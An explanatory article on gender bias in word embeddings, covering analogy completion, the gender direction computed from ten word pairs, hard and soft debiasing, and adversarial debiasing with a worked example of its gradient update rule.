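# Debiasing word embeddings with a gender direction and an adversarial discriminator: what happens to analogy completion

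## How do word vectors complete analogies, and where do stereotyped answers come from?

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector (a list of numbers) learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Around 2013, researchers found that adding and subtracting these vectors can complete analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The same arithmetic completes "he is to doctor as she is to ?" with "nurse". Debiasing means trying to remove stereotyped answers like "nurse" while keeping answers like "queen".

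These embeddings are now old technology. They give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, treats them as the basis for the embeddings inside current language models, where a word's vector changes with the sentence around it.

### Learning vectors from contexts

Linguists observed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, and all the methods rest on this observation. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sauteed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach is, will guess that it is a leafy green.

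The crudest embedding just counts. A program goes through a corpus (a large body of text) and tallies, for each word, which other words fall within a few places of it. These are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

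Each row is a vector. One way to compare two rows is the dot product: multiply the entries column by column and add up the results. Cherry and strawberry give 27,004. Cherry and information give 44,443, which is the wrong way round, and it happens because information is a much more common word with much bigger counts. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by the lengths of the two vectors:

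cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the five columns above, cherry and strawberry score 0.97, while cherry and information score 0.02. If every vector has been rescaled to length 1, as in many embeddings, the dot product equals the cosine.

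Count vectors are as long as the vocabulary and mostly zeros. The word2vec software learns much shorter vectors, usually a few hundred numbers long, by predicting words from other words near them. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. The "continuous bag-of-words" version predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. The skip-gram version starts from one word and predicts the words around it, up to ten places away in the paper's experiments, with closer words sampled more often. Training gradually adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions. Words that appear in similar contexts require similar predictions, so their vectors become similar. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov,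 Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), introduces negative sampling, a training method that needs less computation because the model only has to distinguish a true neighbour from a handful of random words.

GloVe, a method from Stanford, goes back to the full table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words ice and steam. Among the words near ice, solid is 8.9 times as common as among the words near steam. For gas the ratio is 0.085. Water and fashion do nothing to separate ice from steam, and their ratios are close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). Since the ratios seem to carry the meaning, GloVe fits the vectors so that the dot product of a word and a context word, plus a constant for each, comes close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so:

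(ice − steam) · solid ≈ log [ P(solid near ice) / P(solid near steam) ]

This is why the difference between two word vectors is meaningful. It reflects which contexts distinguish the two words. As with ice and steam, the difference she − he reflects which words appear more often near she than near he in the corpus. These will include words like mother and any profession mentioned mainly in connection with women.

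### Completing an analogy

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for royalty:

- he = (1, 0)
- she = (−1, 0)
- king = (1, 1)
- queen = (−1, 1)

For a question of the form "a is to b as c is to ?", the rule is to compute b + c − a. So for "he is to she as king is to ?":

she + king − he = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

The step from he to she is (−2, 0). Adding it to king gives queen, because it flips the gender coordinate and leaves the royalty coordinate unchanged.

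In a real embedding no column has a label like "royalty", and the sum almost never lands exactly on a word. The program therefore searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with b + c − a. When all the word vectors have length 1, this is the same as choosing the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, b) + cos(d, c) − cos(d, a)

which is how Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, write the standard method. This version makes it easier to see where nurse comes from. In "he is to doctor as she is to ?", the winning word has to be similar to doctor, similar to she and dissimilar to he. Nurse and doctor share a lot of contexts, hospitals above all. If the corpus also mentions nurses mostly as women, then nurse beats surgeon and physician on the other two terms. On vectors learned from Google News, nurse is indeed what comes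 out. The formula contains nothing that could separate a gender difference in the definition of a word, as with queen, from one that merely reflects who tends to hold a job in news stories.

Standard code also never returns any of the three input words. Mikolov and colleagues mention in passing that they discard them. Nissim and colleagues found the same restriction in word2vec, in the popular gensim library and in the code behind the best-known study of gender bias in embeddings. The code excludes these words because the step from a to b is often short, which leaves the sum so close to c that the nearest word is frequently c itself. In the doctor question, this rule prevents the program from returning doctor, even when doctor is the nearest word.

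### The Google analogy set

Mikolov and colleagues built a test of how well embeddings complete analogies, now called the Google analogy set. It has 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Five categories, with 8,869 questions, are semantic: common capitals, all capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male-female pairs. The other nine, with 10,675 questions, are syntactic and test word forms, such as think : thinking :: read : reading or great : greater :: tough : tougher. The team wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. For example, a list of 68 large American cities yielded about 2,500 questions. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is marked wrong. The best GloVe vectors of Pennington and colleagues, trained on 42 billion words of web text, answered 75% of the questions correctly.

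Only one category in the set tests gender. It is usually called "family", and a typical question is brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) lists 506 questions in this category, or 2.6% of the set, compared with 4,524 in the "all capitals" category. An embedding could fail every family question and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy, so the overall score is a poor guide to how a debiasing method has affected gendered words.

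The family questions are also all valid gendered analogies, in which the gender difference is part of what the words mean, and each has one agreed answer. A stereotyped analogy such as he : she :: doctor : nurse, where the difference reflects a social stereotype, has no agreed answer. It therefore doesn't belong in a test like this, and measuring stereotypes took a different procedure.

### How stereotyped pairs surface

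Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made the problem famous with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They used the public word2vec vectors trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Besides the completion in the title, these vectors gave father : doctor :: mother : nurse. The team had thought that text written largely by professional journalists might be fairly free of such stereotypes.

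A few striking examples don't show how common such answers are, particularly when a person has picked the questions. So Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the program only the words she and he, and had it search for pairs x and y that fit "she is to x as he is to y". It scored each pair like this:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

A pair scores high when the step from y to x runs parallel to the step from he to she. The distance threshold keeps the two words related. With vectors of length 1, a distance of at most 1 means an angle of at most 60 degrees, or a cosine of at least 0.5. Without some such limit, the best partner on the she side for almost any word is "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than the average word. The search covered 26,377 frequent lower-case words and phrases and used each x only once.

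Ten US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then judged each of 150 pairs. They answered two yes-or-no questions, one on whether the pair made sense as an analogy and one on whether it reflected a gender stereotype. A majority called 72 of the pairs appropriate and 29 stereotyped. The remaining 49 won a majority on neither question, and some of those are plain noise, like kinda : guy. A selection of the votes:

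| she : he pair | workers who called it appropriate | workers who called it a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| queen : king | 10 | 0 |
| ovarian cancer : prostate cancer | 10 | 0 |
| waitress : waiter | 10 | 1 |
| handbag : briefcase | 8 | 3 |
| hairdresser : barber | 6 | 5 |
| softball : baseball | 4 | 8 |
| sewing : carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| nurse : surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| midwife : doctor | 1 | 10 |

The rows at the top and bottom are easy, but those in the middle are awkward for anyone who wants to remove the stereotypes and keep the other analogies. Eight workers accepted handbag : briefcase, although a briefcase is not male by definition. The votes for hairdresser : barber add up to eleven, so at least one worker thought the pair was both a sensible analogy and a stereotype.

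In an earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used essentially the same score to generate a longer list of 1,000 he-she pairs, again with ten workers judging each pair. The workers chose "stereotype" in 21% of their judgments and "nonsense" in 32%. No worker saw a stereotype in 505 of the pairs, while all ten saw one in surgeon : nurse, architect : interior designer and accountant : paralegal. Going by these two lists, roughly a fifth of the generated pairs are stereotyped.

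The workshop paper attributes the stereotypes in word vectors to co-occurrence. If "mother" and "nurse" often appear together, training pulls their vectors together. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because direct counts can suggest the opposite association. The longer study notes that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers don't mention gender when it is what readers expect. A program that only counted such phrases would rate "nurse" as a more male word than "quarterback". The embedding nonetheless places "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male". Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to indirect evidence, since training also draws on the contexts that words share, whether or not the words appear side by side.

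The pattern also seems to hold beyond word2vec and Google News. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each occupation leans towards "she" or "he" in the news vectors and in GloVe vectors learned from web pages. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order).

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) proposed training an analogy-completing model against an adversary, a second model that is trained to predict gender from the first model's output. Gender is defined here as a direction in the vector space. They report that this training preserves analogies like man : woman :: he : she while removing many biased ones. However, the same arithmetic produces both "queen" and "nurse", so it is unclear how any method could remove "nurse" and keep "queen".

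## How is a gender direction found from word pairs, and what happens when it is projected out?

Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten word pairs to compute the direction in the embedding that best separates female words from male ones. They then removed that direction from every word, including "nurse", except those on a list of words with a gender in their definition, such as "queen". Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell later based their adversary on a direction computed from the same ten pairs, so any fault in the direction affects their method too.

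### Ten word pairs

The simplest gender direction is the difference between the vectors of two words, such as she − he. But no two words differ only in gender. "Man" can also be a verb, an exclamation, or a word for people in general, and "grandfather" can be a verb applied to regulations. In their workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "man" and "woman" gave results similar to those from "he" and "she", but noisier. Their longer study therefore combines ten pairs.

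To check the pairs, the team asked workers on Mechanical Turk for words that are gendered by definition, such as waitress or menswear, and for words with a stereotyped gender, such as sewing or football. For each kind, the team kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often. Each pair then served as a simple classifier. With she and he, for instance, "sewing" counts as female if its vector is closer to she than to he. These are the shares of words that each pair classified correctly:

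| Pair | Gendered by definition | Stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

On average, the pairs are nearly as accurate on stereotypes (about 86%) as on definitions (about 88%), and the pair "Mary" and "John" is more accurate on stereotypes than on definitions. A direction built from these pairs therefore captures both definitional and stereotypical gender. Subtracting it from every word would weaken the stereotype in "nurse" but also remove much of the difference between "king" and "queen".

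### Computing the direction

The computation centres each pair on its midpoint μ. For she and he:

- μ = (she + he) / 2
- she − μ = (she − he) / 2
- he − μ = −(she − he) / 2

Whatever the two words share, such as being pronouns, cancels out. This leaves half of their difference, once pointing each way. The ten pairs together give twenty such vectors, and the gender direction g is their top principal component, the unit vector along which they vary most. If dᵢ is the female word minus the male word in pair i, then g is the unit vector u with the highest value of

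(d₁ · u)² + (d₂ · u)² + … + (d₁₀ · u)²

In matrix notation, g is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of

C = ¼ (d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + d₁₀d₁₀ᵀ)

The top k eigenvectors span the bias subspace. Bolukbasi and colleagues define their method for any k but use k = 1. The sign of g is arbitrary because u and −u give the same sum. Here, positive means female.

Centring is easy to get wrong. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally starts by subtracting the mean of the data, and standard software does this automatically. Suppose someone runs PCA on just two pair differences, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), where the first coordinate is the gender difference both pairs share and the second is a quirk of each pair. Without centring, the squares add up to 2 along the first axis and 0.08 along the second, so the top component is (1, 0), which correctly captures the shared gender difference. But the mean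 difference is also (1, 0), so subtracting it leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). The top component then becomes (0, 1), which is useless as a gender direction because it captures only the quirks.

The 2016 method avoids the problem because every deviation from a midpoint has a mirror image, so the deviations already average to zero. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, prove that the method is therefore ordinary PCA on the deviations. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, assume that the pair differences average to zero across pairs, which can't be true if they all point roughly the same way. But their formula uses the uncentred differences, so it should still find the shared direction.

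### How dominant is one direction?

If the embedding encoded gender the same way in every pair, all ten differences would be parallel and the first component would explain all of the variance. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. When they drew ten random vectors instead, repeating this 1,000 times, the shares declined gradually from one component to the next. Other implementations give somewhat lower figures for the first component. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) report just over 40% in *It's All in the Name*, and Kresin and colleagues report about 48%, with nearly 80% for the first five components combined.

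So perhaps half of the variation among the pairs lies outside g, but some of that comes from the quirks of individual words rather than from gender. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) likewise found roughly one important gender direction, and the directions after it looked much like random ones.

The same computation works on more recent language models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) applied it to four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In these models a word's vector depends on its sentence, so the team averaged each word's vectors over 6,000 contexts from Wikipedia. They left out the pair Mary and John because they wanted to test the direction on first names. The first component explained between 32% and 42% of the variance.

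They then trained classifiers to predict the gender associated with 470 first names, either from a name's whole vector or from one number, its projection on g. These are the accuracies with logistic regression:

| Model | Whole vector | Projection on g |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% |

In three of the four models, one number did about as well as the whole vector or better. The exception was Mistral, where the variance suggested that two components capture gender better than one, but averaging them into a single direction reduced accuracy to 52%, close to guessing.

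### Neutralize and equalize

Hard debiasing changes the vectors in two steps. The first, "neutralize", applies to every word that is not on the list of gendered words. It subtracts the word's projection on g and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the gender direction is g = (1, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The projection of "nurse" onto g is 0.6g. Subtracting it gives (0, 0.8), and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 1), which has no component along g.

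This doesn't yet place nurse at equal distances from she and he, because the difference between those two words doesn't lie exactly along g. The second step, "equalize", fixes that for a set of listed pairs. It replaces everything outside g with the pair's average, and puts the two words at equal distances on opposite sides:

- ν = μ − (μ · g) g, where μ is the midpoint of the pair
- female word = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g
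- male word = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The square root brings each vector back to length 1. The two words now differ only along g, and a neutralized word has no component along g, so it is equally close to both. Babysit, for example, ends up equally close to grandmother and grandfather, and equally close to gal and guy, though it can still be closer to the first pair than to the second.

Centring matters in the equalize step too. In the Google News vectors, male and female both lie on the female side of g, possibly because of phrases like "male nurse". Suppose their projections are 0.1 and 0.3, and ν has length 0.96. The step centres the projections to −0.1 and 0.1, then stretches them to −0.28 and 0.28 so that each vector has unit length (0.96² + 0.28² = 1). Without centring, both words would end up at 0.28 and their vectors would be identical. The step can also widen the gender gap within a pair,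 here from 0.2 to 0.56.

Equalizing has a cost. After it, a program can no longer tell from the vectors that "to grandfather a regulation" is a normal phrase and "to grandmother a regulation" isn't. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offer a "soft" version, which looks for one linear transformation T of the whole space that minimizes

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W contains all the word vectors, N contains the vectors of the neutral words, and B is the bias subspace. The first term penalizes changes to the dot products between words, and the second penalizes any gender left in the neutral words. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A very large λ gives the same result as the neutralize step. The experiments used λ = 0.2.

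The workshop paper used an earlier form of soft debiasing, with he − she as the only direction. The team collected 438 stereotyped words from crowd workers, fitted the transformation on 350 of them and tested it on the other 88. The variance of the test words along he − she fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while the variance of random background words changed little (0.005 to 0.0055). In the longer study, however, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing.

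### The exempt words

Which analogies remain after debiasing depends on the list of gendered words. To build it, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 26,377 common words and phrases from their analogy experiment and searched a dictionary for definitions containing words like "female", "man" or "sister". They then picked 218 words by hand from the several hundred candidates this gave. When in doubt, they classed a word as neutral. They treated clothing words as neutral, for instance, even though the dictionary defines a vest as a man's undergarment. They describe the choice of words as subjective and recommend adapting it to each application.

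The 218 words include uncontroversial choices such as mother, king and prostate cancer, but also surprising ones such as deer, lion, witch, diva, maid, housewife, handyman, feminism and obstetrics.

The full Google News embedding has three million words and phrases, too many to check by hand. The team therefore trained a linear classifier on the 218 words and used it to find others, which brought the list to 6,449. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but that is easy when almost every word is neutral. Its F-score is more informative because it accounts for both missed words and false alarms. It was 0.627, where 1 is perfect. The length of the extended list also depends on the corpus. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used the same method and got 2,141 words on a news corpus and 7,146 on Wikipedia.

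Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" on the extended list, but not "godfather". (Godfather is among the 218 words printed in the 2016 paper, so the file they used may have differed from the published list.) They then tested how much the list matters, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. Debiasing is meant to keep appropriate gendered analogies and remove stereotyped ones, but with the 2016 list, only 16.5% of the clearly gendered appropriate analogies survived, along with 80.0% of the stereotyped ones.

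Their own rule doesn't use a list. They compute g from definitional pairs such as man and woman, and a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as doctor and midwife. A word loses its gender component only if its projection on the stereotype direction is larger than its projection on g. With this rule, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones survived. The rule may have had an advantage, since the stereotyped pairs used to define the second direction and those used in the test both seem to come from the crowd-rated analogies of 2016. Still, the projection was the same in both runs, so the whole difference comes from the choice of which words to project.

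### What changed in the 2016 analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported much better results on the Google News vectors. They generated 150 she-he pairs before hard debiasing and 150 after, and had crowd workers judge them. A majority of workers saw a stereotype in 29 pairs (19%) before debiasing and 9 (6%) after. The number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. The debiased vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to ?" with "physician" instead of "nurse".

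The geometry makes part of this inevitable. The standard method picks the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, doctor) + cos(d, she) − cos(d, he)

Once she and he are an equalized pair, every neutralized word is equally close to both, so the last two terms cancel, leaving cos(d, doctor). Among neutralized words, the answer is therefore the one closest to doctor, excluding doctor itself. "She" still affects the scores of exempt words, so "he is to king as she is to ?" can still give queen. If queen were neutralized too, it would be scored only on its closeness to king, like any other neutralized word.

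The score of a generated pair x : y depends on the angle between she − he and x − y. If x and y are both neutralized, that angle is 90 degrees and the score is zero. The new list can therefore contain only pairs with at least one word exempt from neutralization. A pair like nurse : surgeon can't appear, whatever associations remain between the two words.

This fits the nine pairs in which most workers still saw a stereotype:

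- hostess : bartender
- ballerina : dancer
- colts : mares
- ma : pa
- salesperson : salesman
- diva : superstar
- witches : vampires
- hair salon : barbershop
- maid : housekeeper

Each pair contains at least one of the 218 hand-picked words. The exemptions also produced some nonsensical pairs, such as elephant : lion and deer : elk. The drop from 19% to 6% is real, but it partly results from which pairs the test could still generate.

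The team also checked that the vectors remained useful. On the standard MSR analogy test, the score was 57.0 both before and after hard debiasing, and 56.8 after soft debiasing. With the full vocabulary, it was 71.2 in all three cases. Scores on two tests of word similarity changed by less than one point. Debiasing therefore did little general damage, but these results don't show whether gendered analogies survived, because the MSR questions are about word forms, such as good : better :: rough : rougher.

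Debiasing also affected words with no direct link to she or he. Before debiasing, the occupations furthest towards softball on the line between football and softball were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. Most of the new words relate more to the sport, although bookkeeper remained.

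### How much depends on the chosen pairs?

Bolukbasi and colleagues don't explain why they chose these ten pairs. To test how much the choice matters, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, used each pair in turn to check whether 320 professions lean male or female in the Google News vectors. The pairs agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 or 0.45 depending on the measure (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. Surgeon, for example, leaned male on she − he and female on woman − man. Capitalization also mattered, as the results for "Gal" and "Guy" were almost unrelated to those for "gal" and "guy", with a kappa of 0.03.

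This is a good reason not to trust any single pair. It is weaker evidence against g, which combines ten pairs to average out their quirks. Many professions probably also lean only slightly either way, so a small change is enough to flip them. But ten pairs may not be enough for the quirks to cancel.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such word lists from 18 well-known papers on measuring bias and found that 7 of the papers reused lists from earlier research. They also repeated the 2016 computation on vectors trained on about 8,900 New York Times articles from the spring of 2016. One component dominated again. The words furthest towards its female end were herself, Ms, her, she and pregnant, and those furthest towards its male end were his, himself, Syndergaard (Noah Syndergaard, then a pitcher for the New York Mets), baseball and pitching. In a small corpus, the "gender"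 component can therefore include topics associated with men in that period's news, such as baseball.

Antoniak and Mimno then shuffled the pairs, so that a female word might be paired with a male word of a very different kind, such as she with father. No single component dominated any longer, and the words at the two ends of the first component no longer divided clearly into female and male. The shuffled pairs used the same twenty words, and each still had one female and one male word, so only the matching had changed. She and he are similar in nearly everything except gender, so their difference is mostly gender. The difference between she and father also includes everything that separates a pronoun from a word for a parent.

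The choice of model also affects the measured gender associations. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) measured how male or female up to 102,842 English words and phrases are in each of 12 language models, and compared this with human ratings of how concrete each term is. In all 12 models, terms that were more male tended to be more abstract, but the correlation between maleness and concreteness ranged from −0.066 to −0.233.

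There is also more than one way to compute a direction from the same words. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) applies three methods to grammatical gender, the masculine and feminine noun classes of some languages. The first takes the difference between the average masculine and average feminine noun vectors. The second finds the direction that best separates the two classes, and the third uses the direction perpendicular to a classifier's boundary between them. The paper describes the first as particularly robust to noise, because averaging reduces the effect of individual words' peculiarities. Grammatical gender differs from the gender of people, so this may not carry over.

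### Is removing one direction enough?

Projecting out g removes only what lies along a straight line. Vargas and Cotterell tested whether a curved version would work better, using kernel PCA, which maps the vectors into a larger space with a non-linear function and finds the main component there. They measured bias partly with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which here checks whether career words are closer to male words and family words closer to female words. On the Google News vectors, the effect size was 1.62 before debiasing, 1.33 after removing a straight direction, and between 1.31 and 1.32 with three non-linear versions. Other tests also showed little benefit from the non-linear versions, and one version was often clearly worse.

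They conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, while noting that some other non-linear method might do better. In their results, the linear method did as well as the non-linear ones they tried, but most of the association between gender and careers remained after either kind was applied.

Removing more directions doesn't solve this either. Kresin and colleagues removed up to several components from word2vec, GloVe and FastText vectors. Removing the first brought "direct bias" close to zero, which was inevitable because they measure direct bias as the projection on the gender direction. The WEAT scores fell more slowly and unevenly, and sometimes rose again as they removed more components. Each additional removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions and changed more of their nearest neighbours.

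There is one setting in which projection provably works. Word2vec and GloVe both learn vectors whose dot products approximate a table of co-occurrence statistics. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if its entries in that table are the same for x and y. Training learns two vectors for each word, one for its role as a word and one for its role as context. Assume that the vectors reproduce the table exactly and that every context vector is the word vector multiplied by the same constant λ. Then

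entry(w, x) − entry(w, y) = λ w · (x − y)

If w is perpendicular to x − y, the right-hand side is zero and the two entries are equal. Projecting out the differences of all the listed pairs therefore gives the vectors that a corpus without bias towards those pairs would have produced.

The 2016 version of hard debiasing doesn't meet the proof's conditions. It removes only the top component, while the proof requires removing the whole space spanned by the pair differences, which can have ten dimensions for ten pairs. It also rescales all vectors to length 1, which discards information the proof needs. Real embeddings only approximate the table. Because queen and nurse both co-occur unequally with female and male words, the definition treats them alike, so it can't replace the list of exempt words.

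Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. A word that is unbiased between "man" and "woman" may still be biased towards "policeman" or "policewoman", because the vector difference between those two words may not be the same as that between "man" and "woman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this as a reason words still cluster by gender after debiasing.

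## How does the adversary constrain the analogy model?

Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2016 method needs a lot of human input, because people must supply a long list of gendered words to exempt. Their method needs only the ten word pairs that define the gender direction. It leaves the embedding unchanged and trains a small analogy-completing model, the predictor, against the adversary, which predicts gender from the predictor's output. Training adjusts the predictor so that its output becomes less useful for predicting gender.

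### Two models with opposed losses

The scheme works for any model trained by gradient descent. Each training example has an input x, a correct answer y and a protected variable z, which the output should not reveal. For analogies, x is the first three words, y is the fourth, and z is the fourth word's projection on the gender direction g. For a model that predicts income, x could be a census record, y could be whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year, and z could be the person's sex.

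The predictor has weights W and turns x into an output ŷ, and its loss L_P is large when ŷ is far from y. The adversary has weights U and turns ŷ into a prediction ẑ of z, and its loss L_A is large when ẑ is far from z. Each training step changes U to lower L_A, and changes W to lower L_P and raise L_A. Changing W can raise L_A because ẑ depends on ŷ, which depends on W.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (2014), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them apart from real ones. In the fairness version, the adversary receives the predictor's raw output, such as a probability of 0.83, rather than the final yes-or-no decision. That decision usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, so it would provide no useful gradient for training.

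Zhang and colleagues first tested the adversary on artificial data. The protected variable r was 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor received r and a noisy measurement u, which was 1 higher on average when r was 1. Without an adversary, a logistic regression (a model that turns a weighted sum into a probability) learned the sum 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary, it learned roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the average difference in u between the two groups. Deleting r from the inputs would not have worked, because u would still have differed between the groups.

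### What the adversary has to see

The adversary's inputs determine which kind of fairness the training enforces. Demographic parity requires the output to be statistically independent of the protected variable:

P(ŷ | z) = P(ŷ)

Equality of odds requires independence only among cases with the same correct answer:

P(ŷ | y, z) = P(ŷ | y)

(Zhang and colleagues' wording of this definition conditions on ŷ instead of y. This must be a misprint, since their formula conditions on y.)

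Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equality of odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A perfect predictor approves exactly those people. This violates demographic parity, because the approval rates are 60% and 40%, but satisfies equality of odds, because everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does. Demographic parity also permits unfair decisions, such as approving the 50 best applicants in one group and 50 random applicants in the other.

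For demographic parity, the adversary is given only ŷ. If it can predict z from ŷ, then ŷ isn't independent of z. For equality of odds, the adversary is given both ŷ and y. It can then learn the relation between y and z whatever the predictor does, so the predictor can raise the adversary's loss only by removing information about z that ŷ adds to y.

A weaker requirement, equality of opportunity, applies to a single correct answer, such as "will repay". To enforce it, the adversary trains only on examples with that answer. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) found that training the adversary on a sample with equal numbers from each group worked much better than using a random sample, and that even very small samples made the predictor fairer.

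The analogy adversary receives only ŷ, which is the setup for demographic parity. The setup for equality of odds, which also gives the adversary the correct answer, would be useless here, although Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this. Since z is the projection of the correct answer on g, the adversary could calculate z exactly. Its loss would then be zero whatever the predictor did, so the predictor would learn nothing from it.

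If the adversary enforces demographic parity, Hardt and colleagues' objection to that criterion applies in full. The ideal output is the vector of the correct answer, which completely reveals the protected variable z. For "he is to she as king is to ?", the correct answer's vector has a large gender component, which the adversary penalizes.

### The update rule

The gradient ∇L of a loss is a vector that shows how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple η (the step size) of the gradient from the weights. Zhang and colleagues change the predictor's weights like this instead:

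W ← W − η [ ∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α ∇L_A ]

Both gradients are taken with respect to the predictor's weights W. The three terms do different jobs:

- ∇L_P improves the predictor at its task, as in ordinary training.
- The projection term removes the part of that improvement that lies along ∇L_A, and so would change the adversary's loss.
- The α term raises the adversary's loss. The number α sets how strongly.

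Suppose the predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 1), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 0.1. The projection of (3, 1) onto (1, 0) is (3, 0), so the bracket is (3, 1) − (3, 0) − (0.1, 0) = (−0.1, 1). The weights move by −η times this, or (0.1η, −η). To first order, a loss changes by the dot product of its gradient with the step:

- predictor's loss: 3 × 0.1η − 1 × η = −0.7η
- adversary's loss: 1 × 0.1η = +0.1η

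The same calculation with terms left out gives:

| Update | Bracket | Change in predictor's loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | (−0.1, 1) | −0.7η | +0.1η |
| Without the projection term | (2.9, 1) | −9.7η | −2.9η |
| Without the α term | (0, 1) | −η | 0 |
| Ordinary training | (3, 1) | −10η | −3η |

Without the projection term, the predictor improves much faster, but by making gender easier to predict from its output. The α term is too weak to prevent this; α would have to be more than 30 times as large (above 3) for the adversary's loss to rise. With the projection term, the adversary's loss rises by ηα‖∇L_A‖² for any α above zero.

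Without the α term, the predictor's updates would keep the adversary's loss constant to first order rather than increase it. Zhang and colleagues add that gradients estimated from random samples are noisy, so the updates would probably end up lowering the adversary's loss anyway.

Some later versions drop the projection and combine the two losses into a single objective. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) describes its training this way and reports that when α is too low, the model just minimizes its prediction error without debiasing effectively.

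The projection also has a drawback, because it removes the component of ∇L_P along ∇L_A whichever way that component points. If ∇L_P were (−3, 1), ordinary training would already raise the adversary's loss, but the full rule would still discard the −3. The predictor's loss would fall by 1.3η, compared with 10.3η without the projection, and the adversary's loss would rise by 0.1η, compared with 3.1η. A large α can also hurt the predictor. In the original example, any α above 1/3 raises the predictor's loss in that step.

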